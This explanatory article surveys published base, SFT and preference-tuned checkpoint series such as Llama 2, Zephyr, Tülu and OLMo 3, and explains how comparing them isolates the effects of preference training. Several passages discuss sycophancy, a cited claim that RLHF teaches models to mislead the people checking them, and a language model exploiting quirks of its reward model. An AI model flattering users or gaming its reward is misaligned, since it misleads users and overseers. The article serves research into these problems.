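# Published base, supervised and preference-tuned checkpoints: what before-and-after comparisons can show about preference training

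## What does a before-and-after study of preference training compare?

Preference tuning is a training step that teaches a language model from judgements about which of two answers is better, making the preferred answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely. Most chat assistants go through some form of it. A before-and-after study gives the same prompts to copies of a model from before and after this step and measures how the answers differ.

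A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) at one point in training. Some developers publish a checkpoint after each stage. A checkpoint series is two or more published checkpoints of one model from successive stages, and a lineage is all the checkpoints that descend from one base model through a known chain of stages. Anyone can download the final weights of an open-weight model. A fully open model also comes with its training data, code and earlier checkpoints.

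Much of the interest in these comparisons concerns sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or candour. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) note in *Don't Blame The Preferences* that researchers had most often blamed preference tuning for sycophancy but had rarely tested the claim against earlier training stages.

### The stages, in order

Pretraining comes first and uses most of the computing. The developer feeds the model a very large body of text and adjusts the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to the token (a word or a piece of one) that comes next. The Allen Institute for AI pretrained OLMo 3, a fully open model family, on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs, code and similar material (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*).

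Mid-training keeps that objective but uses a much smaller, selected mix of text. OLMo 3's mix had 100 billion tokens, combining the best of the pretraining text with mathematics, code, question answering, instruction following and worked reasoning. The instruction-style text was included deliberately, to prepare the model for later stages. The model produced by pretraining and mid-training is called the base model, and all training after that is called post-training.

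In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a model learns to imitate the answers to example prompts. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 base models this way on about 939,000 prompts, with answers from people or from strong models such as GPT-4o.

Preference tuning needs a different kind of data, in which each example has a prompt $x$, an answer $y_c$ that a rater chose and an answer $y_r$ that the rater rejected. The rater can be a person, as in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), where crowdworkers talked to a model that offered two replies at each turn and were asked to pick the more helpful and honest one. The rater can also be another model. For Tülu 3, GPT-4o scored four answers to each prompt from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness.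 The answer with the highest mean score became the chosen one, and the developers picked the rejected one at random from those with lower means.

There are two main ways to use such pairs. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first fits a reward model $r$, which predicts what the rater would prefer, by maximising the average of

$$\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The language model $\pi$ then writes its own answers, the reward model scores them, and training maximises

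$$r(x,y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi(y|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\big].$$

The second term penalizes moving away from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the model at the start of this stage. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the probabilities have shifted, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the shift is penalized.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) has no separate reward model. It trains straight on the pairs, maximising the average of

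$$\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_c|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_r|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r|x)}\right).$$

In words: relative to the starting model, the chosen answer should gain more probability than the rejected one.

Many recent recipes end with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which uses the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a program. In Tülu 3, the program scored responses to about 30,000 prompts, which were either mathematics problems with a known answer or instructions with a testable constraint, such as a number of paragraphs. It gave a reward of 10 for a correct response and 0 for any other.

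Not every developer follows this order. Apertus 1.5 8B, one of the models in *Represented but misread* (2026), went through reinforcement learning before DPO and then a further alignment stage. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a single reinforcement-learning framework that uses verifiable rewards for some tasks and a reward model for others. A model trained this way has no checkpoint from the point where preference tuning alone was complete.

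### What preference tuning rewards

The RLHF and DPO formulas have no term for truth. True answers are favored only to the extent that raters notice the truth and prefer it, so training also rewards anything else raters prefer.

Lambert and colleagues say a bias towards longer answers is common in both human and model preferences, and they used a version of DPO that divides each log-ratio by the length of the answer. Among the algorithms they tried on an early 8-billion-parameter model, only this version beat the SFT checkpoint it started from, with an average score of 57.3 at its best setting against 55.7 for the checkpoint. Other differences between the algorithms could account for some of that gain.

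The evidence here on confidence is weaker. The Step 3.5 Flash developers give zero reward to responses with overconfident claims or fabricated citations, regardless of the reward model's score. The rule suggests that they did not trust the reward model to catch these faults, but it does not show how often confidence sways a rater.

Agreement with the user is the best-known case. Yang and colleagues cite Sharma and colleagues, who found that people and reward models often prefer a well-written sycophantic response. The most serious worry is that a model learns to make wrong answers look right to the people checking them, which is the claim in the title of *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024).

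Another weakness of RLHF is that the reward model only approximates the raters' preferences. Bai and colleagues split their preference data in half, fitted a reward model to each half, trained a language model against one and scored it with both. The two scores stayed close up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used for training gave higher scores than the held-out one, so part of the apparent progress came from the language model fitting quirks of the reward model it was trained against.

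Preference training need not reduce accuracy. Bai and colleagues found that RLHF raised their larger models' scores on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that tempt people into common misconceptions, and that the gain grew with model size. Tülu 3 8B's TruthfulQA score rose from 46.8 at the SFT checkpoint to 56.1 at the DPO checkpoint, while its average over six safety tests fell from 93.1 to 87.2. The training objective alone gives no reason to expect that pair of results, which is a good reason to measure each behaviour separately.

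### The comparison, and the choice of a starting point

The simplest before-and-after study runs two checkpoints on the same prompts and subtracts the rate of some behaviour in the earlier checkpoint from the rate in the later one. The earlier checkpoint is the reference model. The researcher chooses it, and the result can depend heavily on that choice.

In a hypothetical study, researchers count at each of three checkpoints how often a model shows some fault, such as giving up a correct answer when the user objects.

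| Checkpoint | Answers with the fault | Change to the preference-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | +24 points |
| After SFT | 30% | +4 points |
| After preference tuning | 34% | |

Both subtractions are correct. The 24 points are the effect of everything that happened after pretraining, with SFT adding 20 and the preference stage adding 4. Someone who compares only the base and finished models and concludes that preference tuning raised the fault by 24 points attributes most of the change to the wrong stage. That comparison can also hide an effect of preference tuning. If the rates had been 30, 10 and 30 for the base, SFT and preference-tuned models, it would have shown no change even though preference tuning added 20 points.

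A study of what preference tuning did should compare the tuned model with the checkpoint it started from, the $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ of the formulas. This is usually the SFT checkpoint, but Bai and colleagues had no separate supervised stage. By their own account, they prepared their starting model in a way that was closer to simple prompting. InstructGPT, OpenAI's model of the same period, did go through a supervised stage, so "before RLHF" refers to a different kind of model in each case.

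The later checkpoint needs to be chosen as carefully, since a finished model may also have been through RLVR. *Coopshift* (2026) compares a base, an SFT and an "aligned" checkpoint from each of seven lineages. For OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 it uses the DPO checkpoint instead of the final release, so the comparison excludes the effects of RLVR. In other lineages the "aligned" checkpoint was trained with RLHF, and the DeepSeekMath one was trained with another kind of reinforcement learning, so an average over all seven mixes the effects of different training methods.

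Giving every checkpoint the same prompts also takes some work, because a chat model expects a chat template, the fixed markup that separates user and assistant turns, and a base model may never have seen one. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) uses plain "User" and "Assistant" labels at all 741 checkpoints. It also uses the same conversations throughout, each built on a short moral story, such as one about someone who bakes peanuts into cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The researchers write the assistant's first verdict ("wrong"), and the user then either says they are fairly confident the act was acceptable or makes a neutral remark. The measure is how much more often the verdict flips after the opinion than after the neutral remark. This comparison is needed because a verdict can flip even when the user gives no opinion. At the end of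 OLMo 3 7B's first pretraining stage, the average chance of a flip after the neutral remark was 0.46.

Detecting a small difference also takes many prompts. With 500 prompts and rates of 30% and 34%, the standard error of the difference is about 3 points if the two sets of answers are independent, so the 4-point gap could easily be chance. It takes roughly 1,100 prompts for 4 points to equal two standard errors, while the 24-point gap would stand out with far fewer. Because both checkpoints answer the same prompts, researchers can also compare them prompt by prompt and may find changes that don't show in the totals. A rise from 30 faults in 100 answers to 34 might mean that the same 30 remained and four were added, or that preference tuning removed 15 and introduced 19. For this reason, Huang and Cai record both the average amount of yielding and the particular items on which a model yields.

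### Why researchers need published checkpoints

A researcher could train the pair instead. The preference stage alone takes less compute than one might expect, at least for small models. These figures are for the final Tülu 3 runs, calculated from the GPU counts and durations that Lambert and colleagues report.

| Stage | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 192 GPU-hours | 3,200 GPU-hours |
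| DPO | 80 GPU-hours | 1,216 GPU-hours |
| RLVR | 520 GPU-hours | 2,880 GPU-hours |

At $2 per GPU-hour, the price Ettinger and colleagues assume, the small DPO run costs $160. But developers do many runs before the final one. For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3, they tried four learning rates for SFT at once, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours, which comes to about $74,000 before any evaluation. RLHF costs more than DPO. In one comparison by Lambert and colleagues, reinforcement learning against a reward model took about 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took about 4 hours on one. Training one pair of models may not be enough either. When Lambert and colleagues repeated the 70B SFT run with three random seeds and the same data, the average score ranged from 70.0 to 72.6, so a gap of a point or two between two models that researchers train themselves could be due to chance. Anyone who wants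 to control what goes into the base model also has to pay for pretraining. Training OLMo 3 Think 32B from start to finish took about 56 days on 1,024 GPUs, or $2.75 million.

Researchers can also start from a published checkpoint and re-run the later stages of training themselves. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) did this with OLMo 2 at the 1-billion-parameter size, starting from a checkpoint that the Allen Institute had released with its optimiser state. The researchers re-ran the mid-training, SFT, DPO and RLVR stages, once for a treated model and once for a control. This let them save a checkpoint every 500 updates during DPO, whereas developers tend to publish one per stage.

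The other drawback of a home-made pair is that nobody uses the model. A result about it shows what one recipe did in one laboratory, and unless the weights are published too, nobody else can check it or use the same model to study something else. With a published series, findings about the same weights accumulate. *Coopshift*, *Represented but misread*, Huang and Cai, and Yang and colleagues all studied OLMo 3 7B, each with a different question. Yang and colleagues say their study would have been impossible with only a final model's weights, which are nearly all that is available for many open-weight models. Qwen 3 32B, a strong model about the same size as the larger OLMo 3, was released without even its base model.

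## Which checkpoint series have been published, and what is in each?

To isolate the effect of preference tuning, a researcher needs the checkpoint from just before it, usually the SFT checkpoint, but some developers publish only the base model and the finished assistant. Developers also differ in whether they publish the preference data and in who or what judged it. In most of the series below, another model did the judging, which matters for anyone asking whether models learn to please people.

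### Llama 2: two checkpoints and 1.4 million human comparisons

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) lists two models for release, the base model Llama 2 and the finished assistant Llama 2-Chat, each in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Meta also trained 34-billion-parameter versions but held them back because it had not had time to red-team them sufficiently, which means having people try to provoke unsafe answers. The list doesn't include an SFT checkpoint, a reward model or any earlier RLHF version, although the paper describes all of these at length.

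Meta did a lot of training between the two published models. It started SFT with public instruction data, then paid annotators to write 27,540 prompts with answers. Touvron and colleagues checked 180 examples by hand and found that the SFT model's answers were often competitive with the annotators'. They concluded that they could put more of the annotation effort into comparing answers.

For each comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt, read answers from two variants of the model, picked one, and rated it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better than the other. Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons, gathering those for helpfulness and safety separately under different guidelines. The two Anthropic datasets from Bai and colleagues' work contain about 166,000 by the same count.

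These annotators were not typical users. They had to pass four tests, one of which required them to agree with Meta's own team on more than 26 of 31 questions about answer quality. Their choices were still hard to predict. Meta's helpfulness reward model scored the annotator's preferred answer higher in 63.2% of held-out helpfulness pairs. This rose to 80.7% when the annotator had called one answer significantly better, and fell to 54.7%, slightly above chance, when the difference was negligible. Llama 2-Chat learned from the reward models, so it was trained on a noisy version of the annotators' preferences.

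Touvron and colleagues then trained five successive versions, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. For the early versions they used rejection sampling, in which the model generates many answers to a prompt and is then trained, as in SFT, on the one the reward model scores highest. After V4 they added proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF. New comparisons arrived every week, and annotators judged answers from the latest models, so the later preference data depends on checkpoints that were never released.

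Even a full set of the five versions would be hard to compare. Meta used only the 70B model to generate candidate answers for rejection sampling, then trained the smaller models on the best ones. Part of the difference between the 7B base and chat models therefore comes from imitating a model ten times as large. After V3, Meta also added Ghost Attention, a fine-tuning step that trains the model to keep following an instruction given at the start of a conversation.

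V3 was trained only on samples from V2, and it was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems. Meta fixed this by mixing in the best samples from all the previous versions. The loss of rhyme is a before-and-after finding, but Touvron and colleagues support it only with their own reading of the outputs. Nobody else can repeat that comparison or the ones in their chart of progress from version to version. According to Meta's own reward models, Llama 2-Chat overtook ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety after V3. The margin was smaller when GPT-4 was the judge, though the last version still won more than 60% of the time.

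Comparing the two published models, Llama 2 and Llama 2-Chat, shows the combined effect of everything Meta did after pretraining. Llama 2-Chat was trained on an unusually large amount of human preference data, but researchers can't use the published checkpoints to separate the effect of that data from the effect of SFT.

### Zephyr: an SFT checkpoint, with GPT-4 as the judge

Hugging Face, which hosts most open models, released Zephyr in October 2023. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (*Zephyr*, 2023) trained it from Mistral 7B, a base model from the French company Mistral AI, without human annotation.

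Tunstall and colleagues took their SFT data from UltraChat, a set of 1.47 million dialogues written by GPT-3.5-Turbo. A model trained on the whole set made capitalization errors and tended to open its answers with remarks such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when asked how to clean a car. The team corrected the capitalization in the data, filtered out the unwanted answers and kept about 200,000 dialogues.

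The preference data came from UltraFeedback, which has 64,000 prompts with four answers each, written by a variety of other models. GPT-4 scored every answer on criteria such as instruction-following, honesty and helpfulness. Tunstall and colleagues then paired the top-scoring answer with a random one of the other three, a rule Tülu 3 later used too. They chose a random answer instead of the worst one because it made the pairs more varied and the two answers in each pair harder to tell apart.

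Zephyr's DPO stage used GPT-4's scores instead of human comparisons, though human preferences still had an indirect influence because OpenAI trained GPT-4 with RLHF. If a researcher found that this stage increased flattery, that would be evidence about GPT-4's scores, but it wouldn't show whether people would have rewarded the same answers.

The published pair allows a clean comparison of the two stages. Tunstall and colleagues report results on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rates answers from 1 to 10, and on AlpacaEval, which measures how often GPT-4 prefers the model's answer to one from an older OpenAI model.

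| Mistral 7B after | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| DPO alone, without SFT | 4.76 | 30.8% |
| SFT | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| SFT, then one pass of DPO | 7.00 | 86.1% |
| SFT, then three passes of DPO (the released Zephyr) | 7.34 | 90.6% |

GPT-4 judged both the training data and the tests, so some of the gain may come from the model learning which answers GPT-4 rates highly. Tunstall and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 favours models trained on its own output, as well as long answers that may be wrong. They also saw clear signs of memorisation, with the model ranking the training pairs perfectly after one pass over the preference data. They trained it for three passes anyway because the benchmark scores were still rising.

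Nobody publishes a DPO checkpoint made straight from this base model because, without SFT, the model did not learn to use the chat template. It repeatedly printed the template's markers after its answers (first row of the table).

In one of the examples that Tunstall and colleagues chose to show Zephyr's improvement, a startup invests $8,000 in its first year and half as much in its second. Asked for the total, the SFT model answers $16,000 with no working, while the DPO model shows its steps and correctly answers $12,000. The next question is how much the company will invest in the third year if it halves the amount again. The SFT model answers $8,000. The DPO model correctly answers $2,000, but adds without being asked that the three-year total will be $12,000, although the three amounts it lists add up to $14,000. A single hand-picked example cannot show how common such mistakes are, but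 it does show why length and correctness need to be measured separately.

Tunstall and colleagues say that their models, data and code are public, but they do not name the SFT checkpoint. Hugging Face published it separately as mistral-7b-sft-beta.

### Tülu 2: the same preference recipe at three sizes

*Camels in a Changing Climate* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2023), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), applied Zephyr's preference recipe to Llama 2. The team fine-tuned the 7B, 13B and 70B base models on 326,154 examples from eleven sources. The largest source was ShareGPT, with 114,046 conversations with ChatGPT that users had shared online. The team then ran DPO on UltraFeedback for three passes, using Zephyr's settings, and published the SFT and DPO checkpoints at every size, along with the data and code.

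With three sizes, a researcher can check whether an effect holds across scale.

| Change from SFT to DPO, in points | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (GPT-4's preference) | +11.2 | +10.6 | +8.5 |
| MMLU (exam-style knowledge questions) | +0.3 | −0.1 | +0.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | +0.5 | +3.5 | −1.5 |
| TydiQA (questions in several languages) | −1.9 | −13.5 | −17.8 |

GPT-4 rated the answers much higher after DPO, while knowledge scores stayed about the same. TydiQA scores fell sharply at two of the three model sizes, which chat benchmarks alone would not show. At 7B, the two GPT-4-judged tests moved in opposite directions, with the AlpacaEval win rate rising by 11 points and the MT-Bench score slipping from 6.30 to 6.27. The average AlpacaEval answer also became about 15% longer.

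Ivison and colleagues also found that UltraFeedback, which was used to train Zephyr, includes prompts from TruthfulQA, the benchmark of common misconceptions. They therefore left TruthfulQA out of every comparison that included a model trained on UltraFeedback. Tunstall and colleagues had reported a TruthfulQA score of 57.44 for Zephyr, higher than that of any other 7B model in their table, but the overlap makes that score hard to interpret. A study of whether preference tuning makes models please people at the expense of accuracy therefore can't use TruthfulQA, one of the most obvious tests, on either series.

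Meta never released Llama 2-Chat's SFT checkpoint, and Tülu 2's SFT checkpoint is not a good substitute, even though the two models share a base. On GSM8K, Llama 2-Chat 7B gets 12.0%, while Tülu 2 7B gets 34.0% before any preference tuning. Ivison and colleagues' SFT data included GSM8K's training problems, while Meta's annotators wrote a different set of examples. Subtracting one model's score from the other's would mix the effect of Meta's preference training with the effect of the different SFT data.

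### Tülu 3: three stages, three sizes and a reward model

Ai2 released Tülu 3 in November 2024, built on Meta's Llama 3.1 base models at 8 and 70 billion parameters. Lambert and colleagues list an SFT checkpoint, a DPO checkpoint and a final checkpoint after RLVR at each size.

The release also includes one reward model with 8 billion parameters. Tülu 3's preference stage used DPO rather than this reward model. Lambert and colleagues used a reward model to initialise the value model, the part of the reinforcement-learning setup that estimates how much reward an answer is likely to earn.

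The Tülu 3 team built most of its preference data with an updated version of the UltraFeedback method. A newer pool of open and proprietary models wrote the answers, and GPT-4o judged them. In 19,444 pairs, one of the two answers came from the Tülu 3 SFT model. Including answers from the model about to be trained improved results after DPO.

Lambert and colleagues built some pairs without a judge. To teach the model to follow precise instructions, they took a prompt with several constraints and had GPT-4o rewrite it with one of them relaxed. An answer to the relaxed prompt then became the rejected answer to the original, because it breaks a constraint. The final 8B preference set has 19,890 such pairs.

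Lambert and colleagues also tested whether the choice of judge matters. They had five models, including GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1, judge the same 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts and answers, then ran DPO separately on each set of judgements. The resulting models' average scores ranged only from 56.6 to 57.3, which suggests the choice matters little for general ability. But the average covers knowledge, reasoning, coding, chat and safety, not sycophancy, so the judges could still differ in how much they reward agreement with the user.

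The 8B and 70B models were trained on different preference data, with 271,409 pairs for the 8B model and 334,302 for the 70B. The 70B set leaves out the pairs with the broken constraint and adds 82,783 pairs built on more prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. If DPO has a different effect at the two sizes, the cause could be the size or the data.

For both sets, Lambert and colleagues used a version of UltraFeedback without the TruthfulQA prompts. The leak that invalidated the TruthfulQA test for Zephyr and Tülu 2 therefore does not explain why Tülu 3 8B's score rose at the DPO stage.

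Lambert and colleagues repeated SFT with different random seeds at both sizes and kept the best run. In the final RLVR runs, they evaluated a checkpoint every 40 to 100 steps and kept the one with the best score on their development benchmarks. A one-point gain on one of those benchmarks may therefore partly reflect the choice of checkpoint.

Ai2 added a 405B version in January 2025, again with SFT, DPO and RLVR checkpoints and its own published preference set. Ai2's *Scaling the Tülu 3 post-training recipes* (2025) reports that, in the final RLVR stage, training only on problems from the MATH benchmark's training set worked better for this model. The smaller models also trained on school mathematics and instruction-following. The 405B run used 256 GPUs and ended when the team reached its compute limits. The final model is the last checkpoint saved, and Ai2 thinks more training might have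 improved it further.

The scores that Lambert and colleagues report at each stage show what a complete series makes visible.

| Benchmark | Size | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (adjusted for answer length) | 8B | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 |
| | 70B | 26.3 | 49.6 | 49.8 |
| | 405B | 30.4 | 49.8 | 51.4 |
| MATH | 8B | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 |
| | 70B | 53.7 | 62.3 | 63.0 |
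| | 405B | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 |
| Safety (average of six tests) | 8B | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |
| | 70B | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 |
| | 405B | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 |

Nearly all of the gain on AlpacaEval 2 comes at the DPO stage at every size, as one would expect from training on the preferences of one GPT model and testing with another. Safety scores fall at the same stage at every size. The mathematics result at 405B is the best argument for publishing the middle checkpoint. DPO lowered the score by 3.5 points before RLVR raised it by 7.4, but someone with only the SFT and final models would see just a gain of 3.9 points.

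Lambert and colleagues list one Tülu 3 checkpoint per stage, so researchers cannot see whether a behaviour changed early or late in DPO. Meta has not published the pretraining data for Llama 3.1, the base model for Tülu 3, so outside researchers cannot check what it was trained on.

### OLMo: open from pretraining onwards

Ai2 did publish the pretraining data for its own OLMo models. OLMo 2, whose first models came out in the same month as Tülu 3, has versions with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. Ai2 trained them with much the same sequence of SFT, DPO and RLVR, again using GPT-4o to judge preferences, and published a checkpoint from each stage. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* re-ran the later stages of this series.

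OLMo 3 followed in late 2025, in sizes of 7 and 32 billion parameters. Ettinger and colleagues publish the data, code and checkpoints of every stage, which they call the "model flow", including intermediate checkpoints from base training. They also publish the 9 trillion tokens of cleaned source text from which they drew the pretraining mix. Researchers can therefore look for a behaviour at stages long before post-training, as Huang and Cai did.

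After pretraining and mid-training, base training has a third stage that teaches the model to handle long documents. It uses 50 billion tokens for the 7B model and 100 billion for the 32B model. The 32B model's mid-training consisted of two parallel runs, whose weights the developers then merged. This merge matters when plotting a behaviour against training time.

Ai2 trains three lines of models from the same base:

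- **Think** writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. It goes through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning.
- **Instruct** gives short, direct answers without the reasoning. It goes through the same three stages with different data.
- **RL-Zero** goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with no SFT and no preference tuning. It exists only at 7B, in separate versions for mathematics, code, instruction-following and a general set of tasks, plus one that mixes them.

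The developers made RL-Zero to study how pretraining data affects reinforcement learning, and they removed overlaps between its training problems and the pretraining and mid-training data. It also serves as a rough control for preference tuning. If a fault appears in RL-Zero, preference pairs were not necessary to produce it. If a fault appears in Instruct but not in RL-Zero, the evidence that preference pairs caused it is weaker, because RL-Zero also had no SFT.

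The "3.1" in some names marks a later release. OLMo 3.1 Think 32B was trained with reinforcement learning for longer than OLMo 3 Think 32B, so comparing them is useful for studying that stage. The 32B Instruct model exists only as version 3.1. RL-Zero has 3.1 versions for mathematics and code.

The last stage of Think is only partly RLVR. Ettinger and colleagues extended the training from mathematics and instruction-following to code and general chat, and they describe some of the prompts as non-verifiable. A program cannot check whether a chat reply is good, so a language model judges the replies to those prompts. A change between the DPO and final checkpoints could therefore come from the judge model's scores as well as from verified answers.

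#### How the OLMo 3 preference pairs were built

The OLMo 3 preference data departs from the UltraFeedback method. Ettinger and colleagues follow what Geng and colleagues (2025) call delta learning, the idea that DPO depends mainly on the difference between the chosen and rejected answers. Because the DPO formula only compares the two answers, even two mediocre ones can be useful for training if one is reliably better. Geng and colleagues improved an 8B model using chosen answers from a 3B model and rejected answers from a 1.5B model.

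In this method, the developers send each prompt to a stronger model and a weaker one and assume that the stronger model's answer is better, so no judge has to score the pairs. For Think, the chosen answers came from Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and the rejected ones from Qwen 3 0.6B, a much smaller model in the same family. Ettinger and colleagues say that this stage improved the model's reasoning beyond what SFT alone could provide and prepared it for reinforcement learning.

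For OLMo 3 Instruct, the developers extended the method to multi-turn conversations and adjusted answer lengths in the data to encourage concise replies. Most preference data pushes models towards longer answers, so if a researcher found that OLMo 3 Instruct became briefer at the DPO stage, the change would reflect this deliberate choice.

This construction changes what a before-and-after study can show. Suppose OLMo 3 Think flattered users more after DPO. Since no rater had preferred flattery, the likelier explanation would be that Qwen 3 32B's answers were more flattering than Qwen 3 0.6B's on the same prompts, and that DPO moved OLMo in that direction. Researchers can check this because the pairs are public. The result would be little evidence about human raters, except insofar as Alibaba's own preference training had shaped the Qwen models.

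OLMo 3 Think and Instruct share a base model, but Ai2 gave each its own data for SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, so a comparison between them isn't controlled either.

### Other series

Hugging Face's SmolLM3, a 3B model from 2025, has published checkpoints from pretraining and later stages. Its preference stage used a variant of DPO, with Tülu 3's preference data for ordinary answers and new pairs from Qwen 3 32B and Qwen 3 0.6B for answers with reasoning. The model is useful for checking whether findings about either kind of data hold on a second model, and it is small enough to run on modest hardware.

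Apertus 1.5, from a group of Swiss universities, has base, SFT, reinforcement-learning, DPO and final checkpoints. Reinforcement learning comes before DPO in this series, so the reinforcement-learning checkpoint is the right baseline for measuring the effect of DPO. Comparing the SFT and DPO checkpoints would measure the combined effect of reinforcement learning and DPO.

Shanghai AI Laboratory's InternLM2, from 2024, includes a chat model from before RLHF and one from after it. Meta never released such a pair for Llama 2. Outsiders cannot inspect InternLM2's preference data, so they can measure what changed during RLHF but cannot look up which preferences caused the changes.

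NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade starts from Qwen 3 base models and trains them in a series of reinforcement-learning stages, each for one kind of task, beginning with RLHF. The later stages add a good deal of training, which may have strengthened or erased the effects of RLHF in the finished models.

A few releases serve narrower purposes. Arcee AI published Trinity-Large-TrueBase, a base model trained without instruction data. Academic groups built the Archangel and AlpacaFarm sets to compare preference methods under matched conditions.

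### The main series side by side

In the table, "intermediate steps" means checkpoints saved partway through a stage.

| Series | Sizes (billions of parameters) | Stages released | Intermediate steps | Data released | Who or what judged the preferences | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 7, 13, 70 | Base, final chat model | None | None | Annotators working for Meta | SFT checkpoint, earlier RLHF versions, reward models, all training data |
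| Zephyr | 7 | Base (from Mistral AI), SFT, DPO | None | SFT and preference data | GPT-4 | Pretraining data |
| Tülu 2 | 7, 13, 70 | Base (from Meta), SFT, DPO | None | SFT and preference data | GPT-4 | Pretraining data |
| Tülu 3 | 8, 70, 405 | Base (from Meta), SFT, DPO, RLVR; one 8B reward model | None | SFT, preference and RLVR data | GPT-4o; no judge for pairs with a broken constraint | Pretraining data, steps within DPO |
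| OLMo 2 | 1, 7, 13, 32 | Base, SFT, DPO, RLVR | Base training | All stages | GPT-4o | Steps within DPO |
| OLMo 3 and 3.1 | 7, 32 | Base; SFT, DPO and final for Think and Instruct; RL-Zero (7B only) | Base training | All stages | For Think, no judge: the stronger model's answer counts as better | Human comparisons |
| SmolLM3 | 3 | Base, SFT, preference-tuned | Pretraining and some later stages | SFT and preference data | GPT-4o for the Tülu 3 pairs; no judge for the Qwen pairs | Human comparisons |

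## What can researchers do with both sets of weights that transcripts do not allow?

With enough transcripts from two checkpoints, researchers can count how often a behaviour occurs before and after a training stage, which is sufficient for many questions. With both sets of weights, they can also calculate the probability of any answer, including those neither model has given, and look at what happens inside each model. If the developer has also published the training data, they can trace a change to particular examples or repeat the stage with something altered.

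### Working out what DPO rewarded

Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in 2023 in a paper subtitled *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*. A DPO-trained model can be used as a reward model because comparing its probabilities with those of the model it started from shows which answers training favoured.

The derivation starts from the RLHF objective, which is the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. For a single prompt $x$, the ideal model maximises

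$$\sum_y \pi(y|x)\,r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\sum_y \pi(y|x)\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)},$$

with the probabilities of all possible answers $y$ adding up to 1. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each probability is zero:

$$r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} - \beta - \lambda = 0.$$

Here $\lambda$ enforces the condition that the probabilities add up to 1. Both $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are the same for every answer to the prompt, so the solution is

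$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the total 1. In words, the ideal model takes the reference model's probabilities and scales each one up or down according to the reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

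The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when a researcher compares two answers to the same prompt. Calculating the other term requires both models, so nobody else can do it unless the developer releases the reference model.

Suppose a developer used $\beta = 0.1$, and a researcher scores two answers to one prompt with the checkpoints from before and after DPO.

| | Log-probability before | Log-probability after | Change | Implied reward |
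|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | −60 | −52 | +8 | 0.8 |
| Answer B | −55 | −58 | −3 | −0.3 |

The implied rewards for A and B leave out the prompt term they share. The rewards differ by 1.1, which the logistic function converts to a probability of 0.75, so the training favoured A as if a rater would pick it over B three times out of four.

Transcripts would not have shown this, because even after training, the model would produce the exact wording of answer A only about once in $4 \times 10^{22}$ attempts. Any long answer is that improbable word for word, so researchers have to calculate the probability directly.

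The final model's probabilities are a poor substitute for the ratio. In this example they give a difference of 0.6 instead of 1.1, which at least has the same sign. But an answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so long answers nearly always have lower values than short ones. Suppose that during DPO a long, careful correction of the user's mistake went from −200 to −190, and a short reply agreeing with the user went from −40 to −45. Training favoured the correction, with an implied reward 1.5 higher. Someone with only the final model would see −190 against −45 and conclude that the model strongly favoured agreeing.

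RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models that Ai2 published in 2024, uses the log-ratio to score DPO models such as Zephyr and Tülu 2. Each item has a prompt with a better and a worse answer, and a model passes if it scores the better one higher, so guessing gets 50%. RewardBench also scored ten DPO models without their reference models, and accuracy clearly fell.

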